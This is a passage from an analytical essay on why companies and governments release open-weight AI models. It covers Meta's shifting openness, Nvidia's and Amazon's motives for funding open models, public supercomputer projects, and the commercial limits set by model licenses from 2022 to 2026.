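In the middle row, first-period use under Harvest is (1 + 1.5) × (5 − 2.5) / 2 = 3.125, which brings in 7.8 at the high fee, and the incumbent earns nothing afterwards. Under Defend, openness of only 0.33 cuts first-period use to 1.67 and first-period revenue to 4.2. But the deployer stays, and its second-period use of 7.5 at the low fee adds 3.75, for a total of 7.9.

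A developer therefore benefits from full openness when it would lose its customers anyway, and from near-full openness when customers learn so much about the model that they will stay. Between these cases, it does best by being less open, so as customers learn more, a developer can become first less open and then more open.

In this theory, laws that require openness can also leave society as a whole worse off, which Xu and colleagues call the openness trap. Under Dominate, the incumbent charges a low fee to keep the customer. If a law forces full openness, the customer leaves whatever the incumbent does, so the incumbent raises its fee and the deployer may invest less in the first period. With the numbers above, the trap appears only in a narrow range, when *k* is above about 0.257 but below 0.267, the point at which the theory's assumptions stop holding. The trap can disappear if the deployer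 can carry its experience over to another model.

Several assumptions limit what the theory can explain. All AI models have the same basic quality, so no developer can lead or catch up. Pretraining has no cost. Most important, the incumbent collects a fee on every use of its model, however open it is. This rules out the usual commercial fear, that a rival will download the weights and undercut the developer. The deployer considers only its profit in the current period. Xu and colleagues compare their incumbent with Alibaba, which publishes its Qwen models and charges for running them on its own cloud. They don't estimate *k* for any real model, but they suggest doing so by giving teams different amounts of practice with one model, then timing them on new tasks with that model and with a rival.

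### Meta opened, closed and opened again

Meta's behaviour fits the theory badly in 2024 and rather better in 2026. In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg said that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so releasing Llama didn't undercut its revenue as it would for a closed provider. Xu and colleagues do examine a company that owns both a model and an app tied to it, and find that it chooses full openness.

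Zuckerberg's tone changed in July 2025, when he wrote in a letter about "personal superintelligence" that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. By then Llama 4, released in April 2025, had disappointed. Kahn (2026) reports in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta later admitted using special unreleased versions to raise some of the model's published scores. Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI, hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and rebuilt its AI work around a new unit.

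That unit's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 without downloadable weights. It ran in Meta's own apps, and a few partners could try it through a private interface, so it was harder to get than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said only that it hoped to open future versions.

Meta closed its model just when it had one that people might pay for. Muse Spark scored 52 on a combined index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind only three models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, while the two Llama 4 models had scored 18 and 13 at launch. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* adds a financial motive, that Meta's huge spending on AI "has to start paying for itself eventually".

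Meta soon began to sell access at low prices. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Zuckerberg described other labs' pricing as "very extreme", with very high margins. Meta and Google can cover their costs from advertising, but companies that depend on subscriptions and paid access can't. Low prices and free weights do similar damage to those companies, and either costs Meta less than it would cost them.

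Meta began its return to open weights on 10 August 2026, when it released Muse Glimmer and promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day. His reasons overlap with those in his 2024 letter, which discussed safety, the spread of power and competition with China alongside a detailed explanation of how openness would benefit Meta as a business, but in 2026 he puts the political argument first. He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks other people discuss. In the essay, he argues that most other labs build AI for companies and governments, so their success would shift power away from individuals. He also says that American open models need to be the best in the world, and that delaying American releases by even a month could help foreign developers.

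Nolan reports that Zuckerberg didn't want Washington to restrict foreign open models and asked it instead to remove obstacles for American ones. One obstacle was their disadvantage in training data, which his defence of distillation addressed. His public argument was therefore also a request for rules that would help Meta.

The old commercial promise is harder to make now that Meta sells access. Fried (2026) reports in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* that on 12 October Meta launched a new family of models that it said could compete at the frontier. Meta kept the strongest, Muse Wonder, closed, and three days after the launch it published the weights of Muse Spark Open. In *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Kitson (2026) relays Wang's explanation, first reported by Bloomberg, that Meta generally doesn't open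 its most advanced technology for security and performance reasons. Kitson contrasts this with Zuckerberg's suggestion on a podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret.

By October, Meta was releasing the weights of older models and selling access to its best. According to Lambert (2026), *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, the released model is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, although version 1.3 was already out. Lambert ranks it below the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, so Meta gave up little that customers couldn't already get for free. Meta's release was still by far the strongest open model from an American company. Its license also requires large businesses to make a separate deal with Meta, so Meta may still earn something from companies that host the model.

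Regulation may have played a small part. Kitson notes that the European Union's AI Act exempts truly open-source models from some documentation duties, as long as they pose no systemic risk. That would favour Muse Glimmer, which has a permissive license, more than Muse Spark Open, which is far larger and has a license that restricts commercial use.

The order of events supports the simple rule that companies keep their weights private when they lead and release them when they are behind, although a company with two models can do both. Zuckerberg's political reasons for releasing weights may be sincere, but they are a poor guide to what Meta will release, because they would apply more strongly to Muse Wonder, which Meta kept private.

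### OpenAI and the Chinese labs

OpenAI reached a similar arrangement after releasing no language-model weights between GPT-2 in 2019 and gpt-oss in August 2025. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman wrote in an online question session that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that changing course wasn't its highest priority. The gpt-oss models came with a permissive license, but OpenAI kept its flagship models closed. It also released only post-trained versions of gpt-oss, so developers couldn't get a base model directly from the release.

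Several Chinese labs have gone further and published their best models. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, gave his reasons in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He argued that a closed model gives only a temporary advantage when technology is changing fast, and that OpenAI's secrecy hadn't stopped others from catching up. He thought the lasting advantage was a team that keeps learning, and that a company gives up little by comparison when it publishes, while earning respect that attracts talented people. This is close to the recruitment argument. A hedge fund was funding DeepSeek, so the company didn't need its models to make money quickly.

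Alibaba has a more ordinary business reason. It sells cloud computing, and every company that builds on Qwen is a possible customer. Xu and colleagues cite a Hugging Face count from August 2026 of more than 150,000 models derived from Qwen. The count reflects how widely people have adapted Qwen models, but it is little evidence of how many of them pay Alibaba.

Releasing the weights also helps Chinese developers reach foreign customers. A Western bank that wouldn't send its records to a server in China can run a Chinese model on its own machines. Lambert observes that Western open models get far more use than Chinese ones of the same size and quality, even though the Chinese models usually come out first. If users hesitate over Chinese weights they can run themselves, they would presumably hesitate more over a paid service in China. A lab short of chips, as Dylan Patel says Moonshot is, can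 also reach more people by letting others run its models.

These motives can change. Zhipu and MiniMax now have outside shareholders, and Lambert says prominent open developers have begun to require license deals from large companies to collect a share of what hosts earn. They are trying to recover some of the revenue they lose to free hosting while keeping the benefits of wide adoption. DeepSeek's position could also change if its models came to lead the field and it needed to pay for much larger training runs.

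### Startups with nothing else to sell

Startups that train open models have the weakest position, because they have no other business to cover the fixed cost. Lambert's 2023 post was about companies such as Mistral and Stability AI, not Meta. Lambert thought they were spending all their investors' money on compute without having a product. They also had to keep up with richer rivals whose training costs were climbing. Releasing a good model proved that a company was capable, but so many companies were doing it that this wasn't enough to sustain a business.

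Lambert thought the open companies could share data and methods, advance quickly together and find products later. If they went on as they were, they could fall behind and get bought one by one in about 18 months as their money ran out. The ones most likely to survive would specialise in a niche and release models for it, which would bring them feedback from the people who knew it best.

Mistral, at least, has fared better than in the second future. It moved away from depending on openness, and in February 2024, five months after Mistral 7B, it launched Mistral Large as a paid, closed model, also sold through Microsoft's cloud. Investors valued the company at €11.7 billion in September 2025. In October 2026 it announced Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, and Lambert noted that it published the scores before the weights. Stability AI, whose most popular product generated images,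 had a harder time. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned as chief executive in March 2024, and new investors stepped in to rescue it a few months later.

Lambert also expected the price of training a leading model to rise about fivefold a year, to between $10 billion and $100 billion by 2028. Costs have grown much more slowly so far, which gives small companies more time.

The central claim has held up better than the forecasts. No well-known startup has yet shown that it can survive on releasing general-purpose models for free, and Mistral survived by selling things as well. New companies keep trying. Reflection, an American startup, announced its first model, Beam, in the same week as Meta's Muse Spark Open, a stronger model that was available to download first. A startup in that position depends on investors or on companies that benefit from free models.

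## Why do chip makers and cloud companies pay for open models?

Anyone who downloads a free model still has to run it, and usually wants to fine-tune it first. Both jobs need chips. A company that sells chips, or rents out time on them, can therefore give a model away and earn back what it spent on the model from the people who use it.

### When giving a model away pays

Suppose a model costs *C* to develop, and releasing it leads customers to spend an extra Δ*D* on compute. The company that paid for the model receives a share *s* of that extra spending. It keeps a fraction *m* of what it receives, after the cost of making or running the hardware. The release pays for itself if

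*s* × *m* × Δ*D* > *C*

Nvidia has a large *s* because it dominates the market for AI chips, and its *m* is high too. According to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results*, the company kept 75% of its revenue after production costs in the quarter that ended in January 2026. If we assume that it also captures 80% of any extra spending on chips, a model that cost $16.7 million, as the compute for Olmo 3 did, would repay Nvidia once it led to $28 million of extra chip spending. Nvidia's data centre business had $62.3 billion in sales that quarter, or about $28 million an hour.

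A cloud company with a tenth of the market and a 30% margin would need the same model to generate about $557 million of extra spending to break even, because nine-tenths of the new business would go to its competitors. In Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, a January 2026 interview with one of the three vice-presidents who lead Nvidia's work on open models, Lambert similarly thought that only a company like Nvidia had an obvious business model for releasing them.

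A smaller seller can improve its odds by raising *s*, either by using the model to advertise its own service or by making sure the model runs best on its own hardware.

Nobody outside these companies can measure Δ*D*, and it is easy to overestimate. If a free model replaces a closed one that ran on the same kind of chip, total spending on chips may barely change. A good free model can also lead companies not to train their own, which Cheah argued happened in 2024. And when chips are sold out, more demand can only raise the price or lengthen the queue.

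### Who supplied the chips in 2022 and 2023

Small compute providers and public supercomputers supplied most of the early open models that came from outside the big technology companies.

| Model | Source of the compute | Terms | What the supplier sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B, February 2022 | CoreWeave, 96 A100s | Free to EleutherAI | GPU rental and paid access to the model |
| BLOOM, July 2022 | Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, 384 A100s | Grant worth about €3 million | Nothing |
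| Cerebras-GPT, March 2023 | Cerebras, 16 of its own machines | In-house project | The machines, and time on them |
| Pythia, April 2023 | Stability AI's cluster | Free to EleutherAI | Its own AI products |
| MPT-7B, May 2023 | MosaicML, 440 A100s | In-house project | Training and hosting |
| Falcon-40B, May 2023 | Amazon's cloud, 384 A100s | The Technology Innovation Institute was a customer | Cloud time |
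| RedPajama-INCITE, May and June 2023 | Summit, a US government supercomputer, 3,072 V100s | Competitive public grant | Nothing |

CoreWeave had started out mining cryptocurrency and was still little known as a cloud company when it lent EleutherAI the chips to train GPT-NeoX-20B. EleutherAI announced the model on 2 February 2022 and published the weights a week later. During that week, people could try it on GooseAI, a paid service that CoreWeave had launched with a partner. CoreWeave got a product to sell and a public demonstration that its chips could handle a large training run.

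MosaicML was the most open about using a model as an advertisement. Its MPT-7B announcement, which Databricks now hosts, presents the model "as a demonstration" and stresses that MosaicML built it with the same tools its paying customers used. A reader who wanted a custom model could sign up, reserve a large block of chips for a short time and have the model within days. The announcement also lists the cost of each fine-tuned version of MPT-7B, from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, and recommends MosaicML's own service for hosting the finished models.

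Releasing MPT-7B for free was risky for MosaicML, because its main business was helping companies train models, and a free base model gave them less reason to do so. But MosaicML also sold fine-tuning and hosting, and companies that found a model with 7 billion parameters too weak might pay to train a bigger one. Seven weeks after the release, Databricks agreed to buy MosaicML for $1.3 billion. That price covered its staff, software and customers, so it is a poor measure of what MPT-7B alone was worth, but the $200,000 training run was cheap publicity for the company.

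Cerebras had a greater need to show that its computers could train language models, because almost everyone else used Nvidia's or Google's chips. Its computers are each built around a single chip about the size of a dinner plate. Cerebras used them to train seven models, with up to 13 billion parameters, within a few weeks and published them all under a permissive license. In July 2023, G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, agreed to pay about $100 million for a supercomputer made of Cerebras machines. Outsiders can't tell how much the models helped to win the order.

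Amazon gained more from Falcon than any of these companies did from their own models, because the Technology Innovation Institute rented Amazon's chips to train it. Falcon-180B alone took about 7 million A100-hours, which would cost $14 million at $2 an hour, though neither side published the actual price. Amazon then promoted Falcon to its other cloud customers, who had to pay for the compute to run it.

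RedPajama-INCITE, two base models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, had both commercial and public support. Together, the startup that led the project, sells cloud services for running and fine-tuning open models, so it stood to gain in the same way as CoreWeave. But the training ran on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, under a US Department of Energy programme that awards computer time to researchers through an annual competition. Summit's V100 chips dated from 2017 and couldn't use the newer bfloat16 number format. Together thought the older format was part of the reason its 7-billion-parameter model fell short of LLaMA's.

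### Why the largest sellers held back

The companies with the most chips did much less to provide open models. Nvidia published its first Nemotron base model, with 8 billion parameters, in November 2023. Microsoft's own open base models that year, the Phi series, had fewer than 3 billion parameters. Google released nothing comparable to LLaMA until Gemma in February 2024, and Amazon kept its own Titan models closed. These companies were able to train large models. In 2021, Nvidia and Microsoft had together trained one with 530 billion parameters, three times the size of GPT-3, but they never released the weights.

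One explanation for why the large sellers spent little on open models in 2023 is that they were already selling everything they had. H100s were sold out, so a free model released in mid-2023 would mostly have lengthened the waiting list. The explanation also fits the smaller companies, since CoreWeave and Cerebras were looking for customers when they backed open models in 2022 and 2023. But it assumes that the large sellers were thinking only a few months ahead. Nvidia was about to raise production sharply, and a model released in 2023 could have helped to sell chips in 2024. It also doesn't explain 2026, when chips are scarce again and the largest sellers are spending far more on open models than they did in 2023.

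The big cloud companies had also tied themselves to closed labs:

- Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and reportedly committed another $10 billion in January 2023. OpenAI ran its models on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft sold access to them.
- Google put about $300 million into Anthropic early in 2023 and in October agreed to invest up to $2 billion.
- Amazon announced in September 2023 that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to use Amazon's cloud as its main provider and to train models on Amazon's own chips.

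Such a deal makes *s* in the formula very large. A lab that has promised its business to one cloud company spends most of its compute budget there, and so do the customers who use its models through that cloud. Users of an open model can buy compute from any provider. The investor also owns part of the lab, so it gains if the lab can charge high prices, and good free models make that harder.

This is a strong reason for cloud companies to prefer a closed partner, but they all still welcomed other people's open models. Microsoft was Meta's preferred partner for the launch of Llama 2 in July 2023, six months after making its big investment in OpenAI. The reason also could not have applied to Amazon in the first eight months of 2023, because it had no stake in Anthropic then.

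Chip makers worried instead about competing with their own customers. Keegan, a journalist at Sherwood News, noted that Nvidia's more recent plans for large models of its own could make it a competitor to some of its biggest buyers. In 2023 those buyers included Microsoft, Google and Meta, as well as startups such as Inflection, in which Nvidia had invested. A strong free model from Nvidia would have lowered the prices they could charge. They could hardly have retaliated that year, because they had nowhere else to get enough chips, but they could have put more effort into designing their own.

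Nvidia's later behaviour partly supports this explanation. Several of the Nemotron models it released in 2024 and 2025 were versions of Meta's Llama that it had post-trained. These were useful to developers, and Nvidia didn't have to pretrain a rival to its customers' base models. Bryan Catanzaro gave Interconnects a less strategic account. He said separate groups at Nvidia had been building their own models and datasets with little coordination, each needing its own GPUs, and that the company had been "a little gun-shy" about openness.

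The simplest reason chip makers and cloud companies didn't spend more on open models in the second half of 2023 is that Meta's Llama 2 was already increasing demand for compute. It was free, good enough to build on, and available on every large cloud. Cloud companies and Nvidia could sell compute to its users without paying to train a model, and releasing their own would have added less demand than Llama 2 already had. Cloud companies had even less to gain because of their deals with closed labs. Fear of offending customers probably mattered most to Nvidia, though none of its executives has publicly given this as the reason.

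### Nvidia's turn to open models

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had changed its approach. More than 500 of its technical staff were working on Nemotron, and it had begun to publish pretraining data, which most companies avoid because of the legal risk. In December it released Nemotron 3 Nano, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3.2 billion of its 31.6 billion parameters for each token. Nvidia trained it on 25 trillion tokens and published the code and much of the data along with the weights.

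The final training run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the formula 6*ND*, less than Llama 2 70B took. That would cost under $1 million on H100s at 35% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour. Salaries, experiments and larger models account for nearly all the cost of a programme this size.

Catanzaro gave Interconnects two reasons why Nvidia pays for open models, and called it a business decision rather than charity. The first is that training models helps Nvidia design its own products. An AI chip is fast because its designers choose which calculations to speed up, and the right choice depends on how people will build models years later. A shift to mixture-of-experts models, for example, changes how much data the chips have to send one another, and so what kind of network Nvidia should sell with them. Customers know some of the answers, but they paid a lot to find them and keep them secret, so Nvidia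 trains its own models instead of guessing.

Nvidia could learn the same lessons without publishing its models. It has a second reason to publish them, because it sells to almost every company in AI and can expect to gain when more people build things with AI, whatever they build. Catanzaro said Nvidia's business doesn't depend on the model, which is why it can give away data and methods that a company selling models would protect.

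Nvidia has used this approach before. In 2006 it released CUDA, the software that lets programmers use its graphics chips for general calculation, and sent its chief scientist to universities to promote it. Catanzaro, then a graduate student at Berkeley, rewrote a small piece of a machine learning program in CUDA in about fifteen minutes, and it ran about 200 times faster than his version for an ordinary processor. In 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto used Nvidia chips to train AlexNet, the image classifier that started the current boom in neural networks. Lambert suggested that open models now serve the same purpose by keeping research on Nvidia's hardware and away from competitors such as AMD. Catanzaro replied that Nvidia wasn't trying to prevent competition, but agreed that it was "very self-interested" in staying close to researchers.

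#### A few very large customers

Nvidia also has a reason to want many customers rather than a few large ones. According to its chief financial officer's commentary, the largest cloud companies accounted for slightly more than half of its data centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all design their own AI chips. If a handful of labs and clouds run most of the world's AI, each will be large enough to bargain over prices and to justify the expense of replacing Nvidia's chips. Thousands of separate companies running open models on rented servers would each be too small to do either.

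Lambert considers this Nvidia's main financial interest in open models. Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), which reprints much of a Financial Times report, quotes an unnamed senior figure at a leading AI company who saw a similar motive and called Huang "an enemy of the frontier labs". This person thought Huang wanted models to become interchangeable so that most of the profit would go to the company selling the chips.

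The argument depends on open models running on Nvidia's hardware. They usually do, because most AI software works best there. But open weights make it easy for a company with its own chips to adapt a model to those chips, so Nvidia's support for open models also helps its rivals.

#### How much Nvidia spends

The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reports that Nvidia will spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models. Wired found the figure in a financial filing, and Nvidia executives confirmed it. The average is $5.2 billion a year, while Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* lists research and development expenses of $6.3 billion in the three months to April 2026 alone.

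The $26 billion may not be a budget for open models only. Nvidia's chief financial officer reported that the company had $26.0 billion in multi-year cloud contracts in October 2025 and $27.0 billion three months later. Their stated purpose was research and development in general. The matching figures suggest that Wired's number came from these contracts. If so, the money also pays for chip design and other research, and the share that goes to open models is unknown. Some of the money returns to Nvidia, because the cloud companies it rents from buy its chips.

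Even at the full $26 billion, Nvidia has risked much more on other parts of the AI industry, including closed labs. *Chipping away at the myth of the indispensable company* (Henriques, 2026), a Fortune commentary written with Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of Yale, reports that Nvidia's stakes in other companies grew from about $7 billion to $99 billion under Huang. Nvidia also conditionally guaranteed up to $105 billion in leases for an OpenAI data centre campus in Ohio. Its support for open models looks more like insurance against depending on the closed labs than a decision to back open models over them.

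### Huang's resignation

On 12 November 2026, Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang, who had co-founded the company 33 years earlier, had resigned as president, chief executive and director amid a scandal over his personal conduct. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive. Revell (2026) covered her first results in the role for Fox Business in *Nvidia interim CEO says 'we’ve got this' as company looks to future*. Quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, which beat analysts' estimates.

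Two days after the announcement, Lambert called Huang's resignation a major setback for American open models. Nvidia still had the same financial interest in them, but Lambert described them as one of Huang's "founder-style bets" and expected the heavy spending to stop while new managers concentrated on delivering chips. Huang had also used his influence in Washington to lobby against restrictions on Chinese open models. Lambert worried about who would do that now, as politicians became more inclined to regulate.

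Nvidia also had deals at stake. According to the Financial Times report posted on Slashdot, people expected it to take part in four still under discussion: investments in Thinking Machines and the chip company Groq, a partnership with Reflection, and the $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face. Elon Musk claimed that many of Huang's arrangements with suppliers were handshake agreements and that Nvidia would lose some of them.

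Kress restated Nvidia's commitment to open models on its 17 November earnings call and said it would expand Hugging Face's platform, according to IT168's *英伟达最新表态* (2026), a Chinese account of the call. She also said that Nemotron was the most used American open model on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, and that OpenRouter's weekly traffic had grown 35-fold in a year. That traffic is some evidence for the link between models and chip sales, although it includes closed models too.

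In *Colette Kress on first Nvidia earnings call without Jensen Huang*, Hinchliffe (2026) reports that Huang said hours before the call that he would be "honored" to return to his job, but the company at first turned him down. President Donald Trump then publicly called for Huang to get a second chance, and on 23 November told CNBC, "I made the deal". Huang seems to have returned soon afterwards, since Henriques again described him as Nvidia's chief executive on 3 December, the day Huang testified to a Senate committee.

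If he is back for good, Lambert's prediction will probably never be properly tested. On 1 December, Nvidia announced that Nemotron 4 Super would arrive in early 2027, built with data and expertise from a coalition of partner companies. A company doesn't start such a project in two weeks, so the announcement shows only that nobody cancelled it in the confusion. The episode matters more for the startups that need Nvidia's money, because it showed them that a change of chief executive can put their funding in doubt even when the company's reasons for paying haven't changed.

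### Amazon's Ergo

Amazon released Ergo, its first large open-weight model, on the same day as Nvidia's announcement. Amazon's cloud service already offered more than 100 open-weight models from other developers, but Ergo is the first it has built from scratch (Gillin, 2026, *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*). It is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.1 trillion parameters, and it uses 55 billion of them to process each token. Companies can download it, change it and use it in products without paying Amazon a license fee.

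Amazon (2026) says it pays for open models because customers want control over their AI, including the option of running it on their own hardware. In *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026), Amazon's Peter DeSantis adds that customers asked for a competitive open model from an American company because they worry about security, regulation and losing access to supply. Demand for open models has grown. Millward cites figures from Databricks, whose gateway passes companies' requests to various models. Open-weight models' share of its traffic rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November.

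None of this requires Amazon to train its own model, since it could host Kimi or GLM. Its chips give it another reason to do so. DeSantis runs both Amazon's AI models and its chip design, and Amazon launched Ergo together with a new chip, Trainium3SR, which speeds up the writing of answers. Ergo produces more than 400 tokens a second on Amazon's existing Trainium3 chips and 2,200 with the new chip added, though only a limited group of customers can use the faster version so far.

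Speed matters a great deal for AI agents, which may write hundreds of thousands of tokens to finish one task. Customers who download Ergo can run it on Nvidia's chips, and Amazon supplies software to make this easy, but the figure of 2,200 tokens a second is for Amazon's hardware. Anyone may use the model, and Amazon hopes that most people will find it fastest and cheapest on machines that only Amazon rents out. This is the second way of raising *s*. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens on those machines. In Amazon's own test on software tasks, Ergo averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task, compared with 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

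Each customer who moves to Trainium also reduces Amazon's need to buy Nvidia chips, on which Nvidia earns a 75% margin. Nvidia and Amazon therefore give away models for opposite reasons. Nvidia wants many independent buyers so that no cloud company can do without it, while Amazon wants customers to get used to Trainium so that it depends less on Nvidia.

It is less clear how closely Amazon fitted Ergo to its chips. DeSantis said Amazon would also adapt other companies' models to Trainium3SR, so the speed doesn't depend on a special feature of Ergo. But owning Ergo lets Amazon prepare the model and chip together and guarantee a good demonstration on launch day, much as MosaicML did in 2023. Amazon released Ergo even though it had committed $8 billion to Anthropic, a closed lab, by the end of 2024, which weakens the idea that such investments kept cloud companies out of open models in 2023.

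### Public supercomputers

Governments have paid for open models without expecting to sell anything. A French grant worth about €3 million gave BLOOM's volunteers nearly four months on 384 A100s in Jean Zay, a national research computer near Paris. During the run, BLOOM's developers learned that they were training too large a model on too little text. The fixed grant left them little room to change course, while a team that could have bought more computing time might have started again.

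Switzerland has gone furthest. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre trained Apertus and released it in September 2025, along with its data and code, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They used up to 4,096 Nvidia GH200 chips in Alps, a public supercomputer. They estimated that training the larger model would take about 90 days on that many chips, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. By the usual formula, training it on 15 trillion tokens required about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice as much as DeepSeek-V3 required.

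A public computer can therefore provide enough compute for a final run as big as those of some leading open developers. Getting time for everything else is harder. The Swiss programme behind Apertus has about 20 million GPU-hours a year for all its projects, so the 70-billion-parameter run alone would use more than 40% of a year's supply. If experiments took 4.6 times as much compute as the final runs, as they did for Olmo 3, they would use two years' supply. Alps also has other users, including Switzerland's weather service.

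The main American project combines public and commercial money. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million over five years for Ai2 to build fully open models for scientists. The foundation is paying $75 million, and Nvidia is contributing $77 million, largely in hardware and software.

| Project or company | What the money covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Grant of supercomputer time | About €3 million |
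| Apertus 70B | Final run, priced at $2 per GPU-hour | About $18 million |
| Ai2's project for scientists | Everything, per year | About $30 million |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Compute for research and development | About $5 billion |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | All compute, including inference | Nearly $10 billion |

Ai2's project has the largest budget of the three public efforts, but Anthropic now spends as much on compute in about a day and a half as the project will receive in five years. The comparison is a little unfair, because most of Anthropic's compute may go to answering customers' requests. The grant is more substantial relative to the cost of a useful open model, since one year of it would pay for the compute for nearly two Olmo 3 families, although it also has to cover staff.

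The $77 million equals about an hour and a half of Nvidia's revenue at its latest rate. By the logic Catanzaro described, the money is also well spent, because scientists who learn to build on Ai2's models will do so on Nvidia's chips.

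## What do the licenses allow, and whom do they keep out?

Nvidia benefits from an open model no matter who runs it, so it has little reason to restrict its use. Developers that sell access to their models risk being undercut by other hosts if they publish the weights, and many of those that publish anyway use the license to control who may make money from them.

### What a license governs

A model license sets out what other people may do with the weights. Most licenses cover running the model, changing it (usually by fine-tuning) and sharing copies. Many also cover hosting, which means running the model and selling access to it. Some restrict training other models on its output. A shop that adds a support chatbot to its website needs only the right to run the model and perhaps fine-tune it, while a cloud company needs the right to host it.

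Under the two best-known permissive licenses, MIT and Apache 2.0, anyone may do all of these things as long as they keep the license notice. Apache 2.0 also gives users rights to any patents the developer holds on the model, but anyone who sues claiming that the model infringes a patent loses those rights. Software companies have used both licenses for decades, so their lawyers rarely need to study them again.

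For developers who write their own license terms, it is legally unsettled whether model weights can be copyrighted. Software licenses depend on copyright, because a programmer owns the code and others need permission to copy it. But American copyright law protects only works with a human author, and training software, rather than a person, sets the value of each weight. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, a license may bind only the people who agreed to it, and someone who got a copy from a third party might not have agreed to it.

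Meta requires people to share their contact details before downloading Llama 2, which should strengthen its claim that they accepted a contract. In spring 2023, Meta relied on copyright instead, sending takedown notices to websites that hosted the leaked LLaMA weights, but no court ruled on those disputes. Lambert notes that courts have not tested much of what developers put in their custom licenses.

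### What companies could build on in 2023

Meta limited LLaMA to noncommercial research, as it had done with OPT, and said it wanted to prevent misuse. After the model leaked in March, many people had a copy, but companies still had no permission to use it in their products.

The restriction also applied to models built on LLaMA. Stanford limited Alpaca to academic research, partly because of Meta's license and partly because an OpenAI model had written the training examples, and OpenAI barred customers from using its outputs to develop competing models. Two researchers at Berkeley avoided Meta's terms by pretraining their own versions of the smaller LLaMA models on the open RedPajama data, which meant paying for the same pretraining a second time. They released these models as OpenLLaMA under Apache 2.0.

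BLOOM's license allowed commercial use but banned a list of applications, including giving medical advice and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Anyone who passed on BLOOM or a model made from it had to include the same bans. BLOOM's volunteers had nothing to sell, so the bans were meant to prevent harm. But a company building software for hospitals or the police had to ask a lawyer whether its product was banned.

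The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi (TII, 2023) tried to charge companies directly for using Falcon-40B. Under its first license for the early Falcon models, a company had to apply in writing before using one commercially. If TII agreed, the company would normally pay 10% of any revenue above $1 million a year that came directly or indirectly from the model. TII also counted any model trained on Falcon's outputs as a derivative work, so distillation wouldn't have avoided the royalty.

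The royalty was high compared with the cost of training a substitute. Falcon-40B's final run cost roughly $1.1 million by the formula used for MPT-7B, assuming 40% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour. A company earning $12 million a year from a product built on Falcon would have owed TII about that much every year. With experiments and staff included, a replacement would have cost several times more, but a successful customer would still have had good reason to train one or switch to a free model.

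TII dropped the royalty on Falcon-40B within days. *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023) announced on 31 May that the model was available under Apache 2.0, which TII described as a response to global demand.

The table shows what companies could do with the main base models of the time. The MMLU scores come from the same reports as before.

| Model | License | What a company could do | MMLU (%) |
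|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B, February 2022 | Apache 2.0 | Anything | 33.6 |
| OPT, May 2022 | Meta's research license | Noncommercial research | 26.1 (30-billion version) |
| BLOOM, July 2022 | Volunteers' own license | Sell products, except for banned uses | – |
| LLaMA-65B, February 2023 | Meta's research license | Noncommercial research | 63.4 |
| MPT-7B, 5 May 2023 | Apache 2.0 | Anything | 26.8 |
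| Falcon-40B, before 31 May 2023 | TII's own license | Sell products with permission and a royalty | 55.4 |
| Falcon-40B, from 31 May 2023 | Apache 2.0 | Anything | 55.4 |
| Llama 2 70B, July 2023 | Meta's own license | Sell products, unless it had over 700 million users | 68.9 |
| Falcon-180B, September 2023 | TII's own license | Sell products, but ask before hosting | – |
| Mistral 7B, September 2023 | Apache 2.0 | Anything | 60.1 |

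For most of May 2023, a company that wanted a base model it could use freely had to choose among models that scored little better than guessing. MPT-7B was more useful than its score suggests, because it was cheap to run and fine-tune, but it was far less capable than ChatGPT. The best score available without a royalty rose to 55.4% on 31 May, when TII removed the royalty from an existing model's license, and to 68.9% on 18 July with Llama 2.

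### What Meta and TII were protecting

Meta's Llama 2 license let almost every company use the model commercially for free. A company needed a separate license, which Meta could refuse, if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users. Fortune (2023) points out that the count was for June 2023, the month before the release. A startup that later grew past 700 million users could still use the model under the standard license, so the clause affected only companies that were already that large. Google, Apple and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, were all well above the threshold.

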